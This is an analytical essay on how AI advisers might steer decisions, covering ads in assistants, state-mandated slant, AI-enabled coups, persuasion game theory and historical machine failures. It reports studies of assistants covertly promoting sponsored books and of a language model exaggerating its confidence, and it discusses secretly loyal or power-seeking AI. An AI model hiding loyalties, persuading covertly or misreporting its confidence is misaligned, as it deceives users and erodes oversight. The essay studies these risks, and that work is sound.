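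Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some uses of AI will resemble social media more than transport. They propose gathering evidence early, requiring transparency and setting standards before the harm is done, because the market won't do this alone. That is sensible, but it means that finding errors depends on policies governments may not adopt.

The public record contains only the errors that somebody found, so it can't establish how reliably errors come to light. The Tromsø case shows that outsiders can catch a bad source list. To estimate how many slanted recommendations go unnoticed, researchers have to give people an adviser with a known bias and count how many of them notice it.

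## The view that the steering would be done by people

Every AI adviser has people who train it, own it and write its standing instructions, and the third view is that these are the people to worry about. They can choose what its advice favours, and they may have familiar reasons to slant it, such as money and power. People who hold this view can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a tool and still expect whoever controls it to use it to settle decisions unnoticed.

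### A small group with a widely used adviser

Seizing power has usually taken many people. A general who plans a coup needs officers to pass on the orders and soldiers to carry them out, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because machines could do work that once needed the cooperation of thousands.

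They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. A few people in a company or a government could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Or someone could make AI systems secretly loyal to a small group while they appear to serve everyone.

Secret loyalty is the danger most relevant to advice. Suppose one company's model drafts briefings for the finance ministry, the courts and the opposition, three jobs that one human adviser could hardly hold at once. If the model favours the interests of the company's chief executive whenever someone asks how to regulate AI, all three get biased advice, and each believes it has its own adviser.

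*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use their AI systems internally, describes how such a group might form. In its scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and, without proper oversight, gradually start using it to pursue personal aims.

Kulveit and colleagues explain that replacing the people in a state's security forces with machines would remove a check on the government. Police and soldiers can refuse particular orders, and a government has to avoid antagonising them, or the part of the population they come from, too much. Civil servants are a milder check of the same kind. An official told to write a dishonest report may object, resign or call a journalist, but an AI system might just write it.

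Such a coup would require AI systems far more capable than the chatbot that helped with the Tromsø school plan. The group would also have to keep its secret from colleagues, testers and rival companies, any of whom would have good reason to expose it. That is easier to imagine if one company is well ahead of the others and few of its staff work with its best systems. The evidence is mostly reasoning about past coups and future machines, so the risk is hard to quantify.

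### Advertising in AI assistants

Commercial steering would not require a conspiracy, because companies sell influence openly. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, had tens of thousands of advertisers and were available in over 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

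OpenAI's rules for ads in ChatGPT are fairly strict. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that every ad will be labeled and kept separate from the answer, and that ads will not influence answers. It also excludes ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics. An OpenAI help page adds that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses.

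In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) compared the official positions of the main assistants as of May 2026. The table draws on their comparison and adds later changes for ChatGPT and Google.

| Assistant | Advertising or shopping feature | Company's stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers on the Free and Go plans | Ads carry a label and do not influence answers |
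| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation | Ads stay separate from the answer |
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Ads above, below and in some markets within AI Overviews; new formats on trial in AI Mode | New AI Mode formats carry a "Sponsored" label |
| Meta AI | Shopping help; chats may inform ads across Meta's platforms | No disclosed paid placement in answers |
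| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchases | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No ads, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

Schwartz (2026) reported in *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot* that Microsoft was still showing ads in Copilot to some users in November. Google has gone furthest in putting ads among the advice. One of the formats it announced in May, in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), places ads inside a list of recommendations that AI Mode generates. The technology site Thurrott reports that these ads also come with an AI-written explanation.

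If a ministry buys ChatGPT for its staff, they will see no ads, because the business, enterprise and education plans exclude them. But an official who opens a free account could see them. The ban on ads near political topics would not necessarily help, since a question about which accounting software a school should buy doesn't look political. OpenAI mentions choosing business software as something people do with ChatGPT.

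Outsiders have started to check who sees ChatGPT's ads. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa set up 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts made to look like those of lower-income people were more likely to receive ads. This finding doesn't show whether advertising ever changes an answer.

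To find that out, someone would have to compare the answers with what the model would have said anyway. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(product, with the intervention) − P(product, without it)

An intervention is anything that pushes the system towards a commercial interest. Its influence is the change it makes in how likely the system is to give a certain recommendation to the same user in the same situation. Suppose a model recommends a certain supplier to 30 schools in 100, and to 50 in 100 after its operator tells it to favour that supplier. The influence is 20 percentage points. But 30 of the 50 schools would have received the same recommendation anyway, so no school can tell from its own answer whether the instruction made a difference. Usually only the company operating the model can run it with and without the instruction.

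People can at least look for a named product. Qiu and Mei worry more about influence that doesn't name one, such as describing a whole category of products favourably, guiding people towards an action or changing what they want over time. Without mentioning any supplier, an AI adviser could keep telling schools that buying software is safer than hiring another bookkeeper. Companies currently concentrate on labelled product ads, the easiest kind to regulate.

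Assistants may affect purchases even when nobody pays for a mention. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) analysed records of people's conversations, searches and browsing, and found that an assistant's mention of a brand can move people who had not engaged with the brand towards it. This gives sellers a reason to pay for recommendations.

### Whether readers noticed a sales pitch

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when an assistant promotes products in its answers. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored", so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average.

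One group of about 400 people used an ordinary search page. Four other groups of about the same size chatted with an assistant running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had promoted.

| What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
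| Search page listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant tried to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across people of the share of books each person named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. Most people scored zero, mainly because they did not suspect anything. When the assistant tried to persuade them without any warning, only 22.3 per cent reported bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

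The warning and labels helped people identify the sponsored books but barely changed what they chose. The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the assistant's arguments.

The assistants praised sponsored books, but their treatment of the other books best predicted whether people chose a sponsored one. People were more likely to do so when the assistant had added reservations about the alternatives or described them flatly. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not control which arguments the models used. If it is causal, people would have needed to ask what was good about the other books to counter it, which is the same difficulty as with omission errors.

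Choosing an e-book is very different from choosing which schools to close. Little was at stake, and most people preferred a $1 bonus to the book they had picked. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up online, which was the most obvious check, whereas an official comparing suppliers can read rival bids and ask colleagues. But a real advertiser could promote whatever suited each customer, which might work better than promoting books at random.

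The ads that companies have announced are also closer to the experiment's neutral placement than to its persuasion. Simply listing sponsored books first in the chat had a small effect, not clearly different from the effect of listing them first on a search page. The experiment shows that a company could steer many customers without their noticing if it told its assistant to sell, but not that ChatGPT or Copilot does this.

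### When a government sets the lean

A government can legally require AI services to favor certain political views. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and they require services that could influence public opinion to go through a security assessment.

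The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the United States government, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. It reported that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. An American agency is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, but the Chinese rules would lead us to expect a difference in this direction.

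China publishes these rules, but a reader may not notice their effect on a particular answer. A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings is obvious, but a fluent briefing on Taiwan may run to several pages and leave out one side's case. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, so an official abroad could be using one inside another company's product without knowing its origin.

### What changes if people are to blame

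If people do the steering, societies can use remedies they already have for bribery and conflicts of interest. Qiu and Mei propose different remedies depending on who is steering: companies should disclose paid advertising, competition authorities should deal with companies that favour their own products, and better security should stop outsiders from manipulating a model through the material it reads.

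The e-book experiment suggests that labels alone may do little. Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims, and having independent auditors examine a model's instructions and behaviour. Davidson and colleagues also want audits for secret loyalties, and several bodies sharing access to the most capable systems so that no small group controls them alone. A municipality could start by using its contract to ask for the adviser's standing instructions and a list of anyone who pays to influence its answers.

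Customers can also protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when their operator nudged them to. The paper found that briefly asking for a table prevented such recommendations in twelve models. That may work well for flights, where price matters most and anyone can check it. It is less useful for a school plan if the same adviser chooses the columns and fills them in.

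All these remedies are harder to use against a government. A government that slants a model's advice may also write the disclosure rules and appoint the auditors, so people have to rely on tests by foreigners or comparisons with models from other countries.

People who fear that machines will come to make decisions unnoticed think this approach leaves too much out. In Christiano's story about proxies, nobody chooses the bias, so there is nothing to disclose. A company might never tell its model to favour advertisers, but if it keeps whichever version earns the most, it could end up with a model that favours them anyway. An auditor who read the instructions would find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues would add that even honest owners can replace people one office at a time because their competitors are doing it.

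The owners may also be mistaken about who is in control. One commenter on the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people who seized power through AI would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. This would make it very easy for misaligned systems, which have aims their makers did not intend, to take power for themselves. If the commenter is right, ownership rules protect against machines as well as owners, but only if the owners are still in control.

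Those who blame people can reply that the same weak checking lets both people and machines steer decisions. A director who reads a plan over a weekend and signs it will miss a bias whether it came from a supplier's payment, a government's rule or an accident of training. Comparing the AI adviser's recommendations for rural and urban schools could expose any of the three, so an office can check results without first deciding whether to worry about people or machines. The public noticed when someone altered the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025, and also when a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users.

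This is a good reason for the municipality to start with the advice itself, but regulators still need to know the cause. A company that sells recommendations leaves a trail of contracts and payments, its employees can testify, and the prospect of a fine may deter it. None of that helps with a bias that nobody chose. Deleting an instruction may remove a deliberate bias in an afternoon, whereas removing an unintended one may require retraining and retesting the model.

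## Can a careful person be steered by advice?

Most of the people who chose e-books with a persuasive assistant did not suspect it of anything, but steering may also work on people who are paying attention. Economists have long studied advice using models in which the person advised makes no errors of reasoning, and in several of these models the adviser can still change the decision. How well the models apply to AI depends on what they assume about the adviser.

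### When a check is worth its cost

Careful people don't check everything, because checking takes time and money. Let p be the chance that a piece of advice is wrong, q the chance that a check would find the mistake, and L the loss if the mistake stands. A check that costs c is worth making when

c < p × q × L

The right-hand side is the average loss a check prevents. Suppose a check costs $50, perhaps for an hour of an official's time, and finds four in five mistakes, so q is 0.8.

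| Loss if a mistake stands | Chance that the advice is wrong | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 | $80 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $8 |
| $10 million | 1 in 1,000 | $8,000 |

If the adviser makes one mistake in 100, the official should check every $10,000 decision. If a better version makes one in 1,000, the official should stop checking, because each $50 check would save only $8 on average. Checking stops being worthwhile once mistakes are rarer than one in 160. But then nobody is looking at those decisions, and the calculation is the same whether the remaining mistakes are scattered or all fall on rural schools.

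Someone who has stopped checking advice should start again when the stakes are large. With $10 million at risk, a $50 check is worth making even if it would catch only one mistake in 100. An adviser's good record doesn't justify a director signing a plan of that size without checking it.

A better excuse for the director might be that a cheap check would find nothing. An official who has lost the skill to do the analysis, or who can check only against the adviser's own figures, has a very low q. A check that works may then cost far more than $50. Suppose the director would have to pay $20,000 for a consultant who would find a slanted choice of studies only one time in five. That check prevents an average loss of $2,000, so the director is right not to order it, even with $10 million at stake.

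Time also matters. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987), an article on game theory in politics, lists what makes information valuable, including how timely it is and what the decision maker is still free to do. A check that ends after the vote is of very little use, and the officials in Tromsø had a weekend and a Monday to complete theirs.

The rule also doesn't specify whose loss L is. A director who closes the wrong school may lose very little personally, while the families lose a lot. If 1,000 municipalities use the same adviser, each counts only its own loss, although one good check would help them all. The rule describes what people should do, and only experiments can show whether they check more when the stakes rise.

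### The judge who convicts too many

This kind of check is meant to find mistakes, but an adviser can steer a decision without making any. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains how, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. She wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. By law he must report everything he finds, but he chooses which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts.

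If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts only the 30 per cent who are guilty. He does best with an investigation between these extremes, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Among 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
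|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the judge knows that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, so convicting is no worse than acquitting. The model assumes that she then convicts, as the prosecutor wants, but this assumption matters little, because she would prefer to convict if the investigation implicated 29 innocent people instead of 30. She convicts 60 defendants out of 100 even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

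The judge is still being rational. Rational updating requires only that her beliefs across all the cases average out to her starting belief, which was 30 per cent. Out of 100 cases, she ends up 50 per cent sure of guilt in 60 and certain of innocence in 40, which averages 30 per cent. The prosecutor benefits because a verdict is yes or no. She convicts whether she is 50 per cent sure or certain, so he makes her only 50 per cent sure.

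The evidence doesn't make the judge more accurate. She would have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everyone, and with the evidence she is still right 70 times, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Her 30 mistakes have changed from freeing the guilty to convicting the innocent. Someone who measured only how often she was right would find no effect.

An AI adviser could do much the same with schools. Suppose a director believes that 30 of 100 small schools should close, and will close any school that the evidence makes at least 50% likely to be one of them. The adviser compares the schools on cost per pupil, which singles out 60 schools, made up of those 30 and another 30 that should stay open. Each of the 60 therefore has an even chance of being one that should close, so the director closes them all. Every figure is correct, and an official who rechecks them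 will find nothing wrong.

The example makes strong assumptions. The prosecutor controls all the evidence, the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the prosecutor can't hide or alter a result. The last assumption is realistic in American courts, because the Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a prosecutor who couldn't commit to honest reporting would do no better, so sixty convictions is the most that any prosecutor could get from this judge by any form of communication.

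That limit protects a careful judge, but it may not protect a director using an AI adviser. The judge can discount the evidence because she knows how often it implicates innocent people. A director who wrongly takes the cost comparison for a fair test could close more than 60 schools. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist who considered the model in an online post about persuasive AI, expects listing all the possible states of the world to be practically impossible in most cases. The judge has only two to consider, guilty and innocent, while a school plan involves bus routes, birth rates, teachers' willingness to move and things nobody has thought of.

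The judge could protect herself further by demanding stronger evidence. If she convicted only when she was 90 per cent sure, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions in 100 cases, and about three of those convicted would be innocent instead of 30. The drawback is that a prosecutor with weak evidence would lose some cases against guilty people. That may be worth accepting when a decision is hard to undo, such as selling a school building.

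The prosecutor's influence also depends on how likely the judge thinks guilt is before she hears from him. If she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely, the highest possible conviction rate is twice the share of defendants who are guilty. He can get 20 convictions per 100 defendants if 10 per cent are guilty, and 90 if 45 per cent are. An adviser has the most room to steer a decision that was nearly even to begin with, as it often is when officials choose between similar schools.

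### Honest until it matters

The checking rule used one error rate for every decision. But an adviser could give excellent advice on hundreds of small matters and mislead on a single large one, and its overall error rate would still be very low. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses this kind of relationship, in which someone has to decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain and can learn about those motives only from what the adviser does. The adviser then benefits from building a reputation by being accurate and useful, and in some situations benefits from exploiting that reputation.

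A simplified case with two decisions shows why. A municipality asks a consultant about a small matter and later about a large one. The consultant is either loyal or secretly working for a property developer who wants the school sites. A disloyal consultant would gain $10,000 by misleading the municipality on the small matter and $1 million on the large one. The municipality learns afterwards whether the advice was good, and never returns to a consultant who misled it. A disloyal consultant will therefore be honest about the small matter, because lying would risk $1 million to gain $10,000.

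The municipality can work this out too, but knowing it doesn't help much. Both kinds of consultant give honest advice on the small matter, so the municipality learns nothing about loyalty from that advice. If it thought the consultant was 95 per cent likely to be loyal before, it should still think so afterwards.

Now suppose that honest advice on the large matter would save the municipality $1 million, and misleading advice would cost it $9 million. Following the advice gains it $500,000 on average (0.95 × $1 million − 0.05 × $9 million). It should therefore follow the advice, even though one time in 20 this will mean following a disloyal consultant on the decision that matters most. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The municipality would refuse the advice only if it thought the consultant was less than 90 per cent likely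 to be loyal.

When trust starts much lower, a disloyal adviser must do more to earn it. Salonen and Wiberg give an example based on a game by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. For each of five terms, a board chooses between a safe candidate, worth 0.5 to it, and a more effective one, worth 1 if the candidate follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if not. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the effective candidate shares its aims. If it were choosing for just one term, it would pick the safe candidate.

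When there are five terms, the board hires the risky candidate for the first four. Even a disloyal candidate, who has other aims, follows the board's policy for three terms to keep the job, then abandons the policy half the time in the fourth. Three good terms leave the board's estimate that the candidate is loyal at one in three, since either type would have behaved well, and a good fourth term raises it only to one in two. At those odds, the board could toss a coin to decide whether to hire the candidate for the last term, when a disloyal candidate who gets the job pursues his own aims.

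The board does quite well from this arrangement, because it gets at least three good terms from someone it would not have hired for a single term. Concern for reputation restrains disloyal advisers as long as they have something to wait for. But this also means a long clean record can be very weak evidence of loyalty, as with Christiano's waiting system.

The arrangement fails if the board knows from the start that the adviser is disloyal, because the adviser then has no reputation to protect. It also fails if the adviser doesn't expect to be consulted again or cares little about the future. A disloyal adviser then misleads at once, which is worse for the municipality today but reveals the problem while the stakes are small.

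Another requirement is that people find out when the advice was bad. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers whose information is imperfect, such as financial gurus. The public can't be sure whether a wrong forecast was a lie or an honest mistake, so an opportunistic adviser can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

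Undetected lies also inflate an adviser's record. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models an online seller of refurbished phones with a public honesty score. When the seller admits that a phone is faulty, the admission always counts, but a lie counts only if someone detects it. Suppose the seller lies about half of the faulty phones and buyers detect one lie in five. Out of 100 faulty phones, the score reflects 50 honest admissions and ten lies, so it settles at around 83 per cent rather than 50. If nobody can ever check how an adviser's recommendations turn out, its score will be close to perfect whatever it does.

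Arcaklioglu and Eksin also give a reason to doubt that advisers would alternate between earning trust and exploiting it. When the score changes slowly, a seller earns no more by alternating than by staying at one level of trust. If buyers know the detection rate and correct for it, the seller gains nothing from managing the score. In their simulations, alternating did earn more when demand was seasonal, which is closer to Sobel's situation, where some occasions are worth much more than others.

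Disloyalty may also be hard to sustain. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a recent model of double agents who serve two rival intelligence agencies, concludes that they can survive for a time but that collapse is inevitable. This is only partly reassuring, because the collapse may come after the important decision has been made.

### What a rival adviser changes

Suppose a defence lawyer can also order tests and must also report the results. The judge is exactly undecided about the 60 people she would have convicted, so very little evidence would change her mind. The defence lawyer could choose a test that proves two of them guilty and reveals nothing about anyone else. Of the remaining 58, 28 are guilty, slightly less than half, so the judge acquits all 58.

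So a rival can steer the judge too, using only true evidence. But the prosecutor then has a reason to order another test, and after that so does the defence. As long as the judge is unsure about any defendant, one side can gain by giving her more information. If both sides can always order another test, the process stops only when she knows the truth about every defendant, an outcome neither lawyer wants.

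This is the best theoretical argument for using more than one AI adviser, but it depends on the advisers having opposite leans. Two AI models with the same habits may be more like two prosecutors, and a second prosecutor would not help the judge. Nobody in a municipal office has the job of defending a school. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI decision support, cites earlier work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. They argued that advocates produce selective information, but that competition disciplines them because the losing side can appeal. To appeal, the families at a closed school would need access to the evidence and enough time.

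Rival advisers can help just by disagreeing, even if they offer no evidence. If two equally reliable advisers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, each has an even chance of being wrong. On a $10,000 decision, their disagreement raises the value of the official's check from $8 to $4,000.

### When the bias is known

A person who knows which way an adviser leans has some protection. Wolitzky (2024) gives the extreme case in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If an adviser wants the listener to take the same action whatever the facts are, and can only make claims without proving them, the claims convey no information in any equilibrium, so a sensible listener ignores them. This result doesn't apply to the prosecutor because he presents real evidence.

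Usually a director only suspects that an adviser is biased. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, models an adviser who may share the decision maker's aims or may always push for one option. Suppose the director sees a 50 per cent chance that closing a school is right and a 50 per cent chance that the adviser is biased towards closing it. The adviser's information is correct nine times in ten. If the adviser has nothing else at stake, a recommendation to close the school should raise the director's estimate that closing is right only from 50 to 63 per cent. A recommendation to keep it open should lower that estimate to 10 per cent, because a biased adviser would never have made it.

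This works well as long as the director knows which way the AI adviser might be biased. A director who suspects a bias, but doesn't know whether it favours rural or urban schools, can't tell which recommendations to discount.

Suspicion can also make an honest adviser less honest. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think her more likely to be racist and will discount her later advice. She may therefore recommend the policy against her own judgement, only so that people will listen to her in future. If she cares enough about future decisions, the policy maker learns nothing from her advice. Similarly, if a developer trained an AI adviser never to appear hostile to rural schools, the adviser could recommend keeping schools open even when it had good grounds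 to recommend closing them.

### Whether AI systems have stable aims

These models apply to AI systems to different degrees. The checking rule does not require the adviser to intend anything. The prosecutor's method requires only a selection of evidence that favours one option, which ordinary training could produce. Sobel's disloyal adviser must keep the same hidden aim from the small matter to the large one.

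A language model could act like the disloyal consultant even without his memory of what he is waiting for. It may begin a new conversation with no memory of the last, but training could leave it with a tendency to slant its advice whenever a decision looks important. Copies advising different offices would then all slant their advice without any coordination, and every office would trust the model because of the good record that all the copies had built up on small matters.

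Park found that current models have stable leans. He gave four models 20 business decisions with two options each, and tested whether changes in the context, such as a crisis or pressure from competitors, would reverse their recommendations. Two were versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation. The commercial models, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, were about as rigid or more so. When Park asked the models to rank the groups affected by a decision, training had changed which groups ranked highest.

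A company that buys such a system therefore gets the developer's priorities, and may not be able to change them with better instructions. But a bias that appears in every conversation is almost the opposite of what Sobel's adviser does. It shows up in testing, and officials who know about it can allow for it.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) came closer to testing Sobel's kind of behaviour. In its game, an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and a user decides whether to pay it to do the task or do the work herself. The agent earns the fee even if it fails, but failures can damage its reputation. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame each failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without losing her trust.

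They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It underestimated how willing the user was to delegate and how safe its reputation was, and in some situations it exaggerated less than the best strategy would have.

Arghal and colleagues calculated that this behaviour destroyed 68 per cent of what the two sides could have gained from delegation. Of that loss, 71 per cent came from information that the reports no longer contained. Even a user who understood exactly how the agent exaggerated could not have recovered that information, because she could not tell which confident reports were true. The researchers supplied the agent's aim by paying it for each task, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would carry such an aim from one conversation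 to the next, though a company that charges by the task could supply the same aim.

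## What the record of calculators and computers shows

Sobel's disloyal adviser exists only in a model, but people have trusted real machines for decades, and some of those machines were wrong. In each case, it matters what the machine got wrong, how long nobody noticed, who found the mistake and what check exposed it. These details are very different for a pocket calculator than for the British Post Office's accounting system.

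### Calculators at school

Cheap calculators reached American classrooms in the 1970s, and teachers soon argued about whether pupils who used them would still learn arithmetic. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended calculators and computers for every grade. Critics wanted young children to master arithmetic first, and in 1986 the textbook author John Saxon led a protest at the council's annual meeting.

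In the same year Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled the results of 79 studies. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally did as well with pencil and paper as pupils who didn't, or slightly better. In the fourth grade, however, heavy use seemed to hold average pupils back. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do, and therefore check, work that a machine now does. The fear of it was mostly unfounded in schools that kept teaching arithmetic, but an office that stops doing its own analysis no longer gives its staff that kind of practice.

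People who know arithmetic can still fail to notice a wrong answer on a calculator. In a study published in 1998 on how much college students trust calculators, Glasgow and Reys set up calculators to give wrong answers. Students often accepted results that a rough estimate should have made them doubt.

### Students with a lying calculator

In *When calculators lie* (2019), LaCour, Cantú and Davis repeated the trick with an on-screen calculator and recorded every keystroke. They told students at two American universities that they were helping to test a tutoring program. The calculator worked normally on most problems and gave wrong answers on a few.

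In the first study, 120 students had the faulty calculator, which added 15 per cent to two answers. A student working out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942 saw 60 instead of 52. In the second study, with another 120 students, the calculator added 120 per cent, which made the grandmother 114. It also gave one multiplication the wrong sign and made another product too large by three. The third study repeated the second with 122 students and offered a small reward for accuracy, a $5 gift card for each of twelve of the best performers.

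LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious on a problem if they entered it again or gave the right answer instead of the calculator's. The shares below exclude students who did not use the calculator for that problem.

| Problem | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7, shown as −63 | not asked | 58% | 39% |
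| 0.5 × 0.9, shown as 3.45 | not asked | 26% | 38% |
| Reported suspicion at the end (all students) | 3% | 39% | 44% |

Errors of 30, 60 and 90 per cent had raised little suspicion in small pilot studies. Most students missed even a 120 per cent error when the problem was a division, because few people have a feel for what 6,766 divided by 12 should be. In the second and third studies, students were much more likely to become suspicious when the problems were presented as stories about people and money instead of bare numbers. A story lets students check an answer against what they already know, such as roughly how old a grandmother can get.

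In all three studies, students who scored higher on a separate test of numeracy, or skill with numbers, were more likely to notice the calculator's errors, but no less likely to use it. The gift card seemed to make students try harder, since their numeracy scores went up, but it didn't make them clearly more suspicious. Students who caught an error kept using the calculator about as often as everyone else.

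The students had little at stake beyond a gift card, whereas an official could lose a job over a school plan. The measure may also miss students who doubted an answer but typed it in anyway. Still, every problem had a right answer that the students could work out themselves, an advantage officials often lack.

LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25². The square comes first, so the answer is negative, but only seven of 120 students in their second study got it right, even though the calculator made no mistake on this problem. Most squared 5.25 and left the answer positive. A calculator can't help a person who has misunderstood the question. The review *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* describes one study in which calculator use was associated with fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones, and another that found no significant difference.

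### A correct forecast that stayed off the air

People can also trust a machine too little. On the night of the 1952 American presidential election, the broadcaster CBS used UNIVAC, an early commercial computer made by Remington Rand, to forecast the result. Polls had suggested a close race between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. With just over three million votes counted, UNIVAC predicted that Eisenhower would win 438 of the 531 electoral votes, with odds of 100 to 1 in his favor.

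CBS did not air that forecast. Accounts differ on whether the network or the manufacturer's staff was afraid to risk it, but the staff adjusted the program until it predicted a much closer race. Eisenhower won 442 electoral votes. Later that night a Remington Rand executive told viewers that the machine had been right and its operators should have believed it.

The doubt was reasonable, because UNIVAC had no record of forecasting elections and its answer contradicted the polls. The mistake did little harm, since the vote count settled the matter within hours and the election did not depend on the forecast.

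### A radiation machine, a chip and a ship

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, treated cancer with radiation. Earlier models had hardware that blocked an unsafe beam, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 investigation.

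At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons, then quickly corrected it. The screen showed the correction, but the machine had not changed its setup to match. It fired a concentrated beam and stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The dose display indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit him again.

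The patient felt a burn and knew at once that something was wrong. But the manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the clinic that an overdose was impossible. The clinic put the machine back into use, and it overdosed another patient three weeks after the first accident. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the error message at will. The fault appeared only when someone corrected the entry very fast, as a practised operator would.

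This happened at a different hospital, about ten months after the first known overdose. Nobody had connected the accidents, and the display had hidden the error because the operator could see only the dose the machine reported. Meanwhile, after an accident in Ontario, the manufacturer had changed a suspect switch and announced that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude.

The flaw in Intel's Pentium processor did far less harm. The chip went on sale in 1993 with five entries missing from a table it used for division. Nearly all divisions came out right, and most of the errors were tiny. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) when he noticed in June 1994 that his results did not agree. He spent months ruling out his own programs and the rest of the computer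 before he blamed the chip in October.

He checked the result by doing the same division on other machines. After he told people about the flaw, anyone with a Pentium could test for it in seconds by dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. The correct answer is about 1.3338, and the flawed chip gave 1.3337. Intel had also found the flaw that summer but had not announced it. The company estimated that an ordinary user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also made a competing chip, estimated that a heavy spreadsheet user would meet one every 24 days, and it stopped shipping its Pentium computers. In December Intel offered everyone a replacement, at a cost of $475 million.

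This case strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that errors come to light. An outsider found the flaw, a company with a rival product publicised it, and customers got new chips. But finding the flaw required someone who needed many correct digits and was willing to spend a summer working out why he wasn't getting them.

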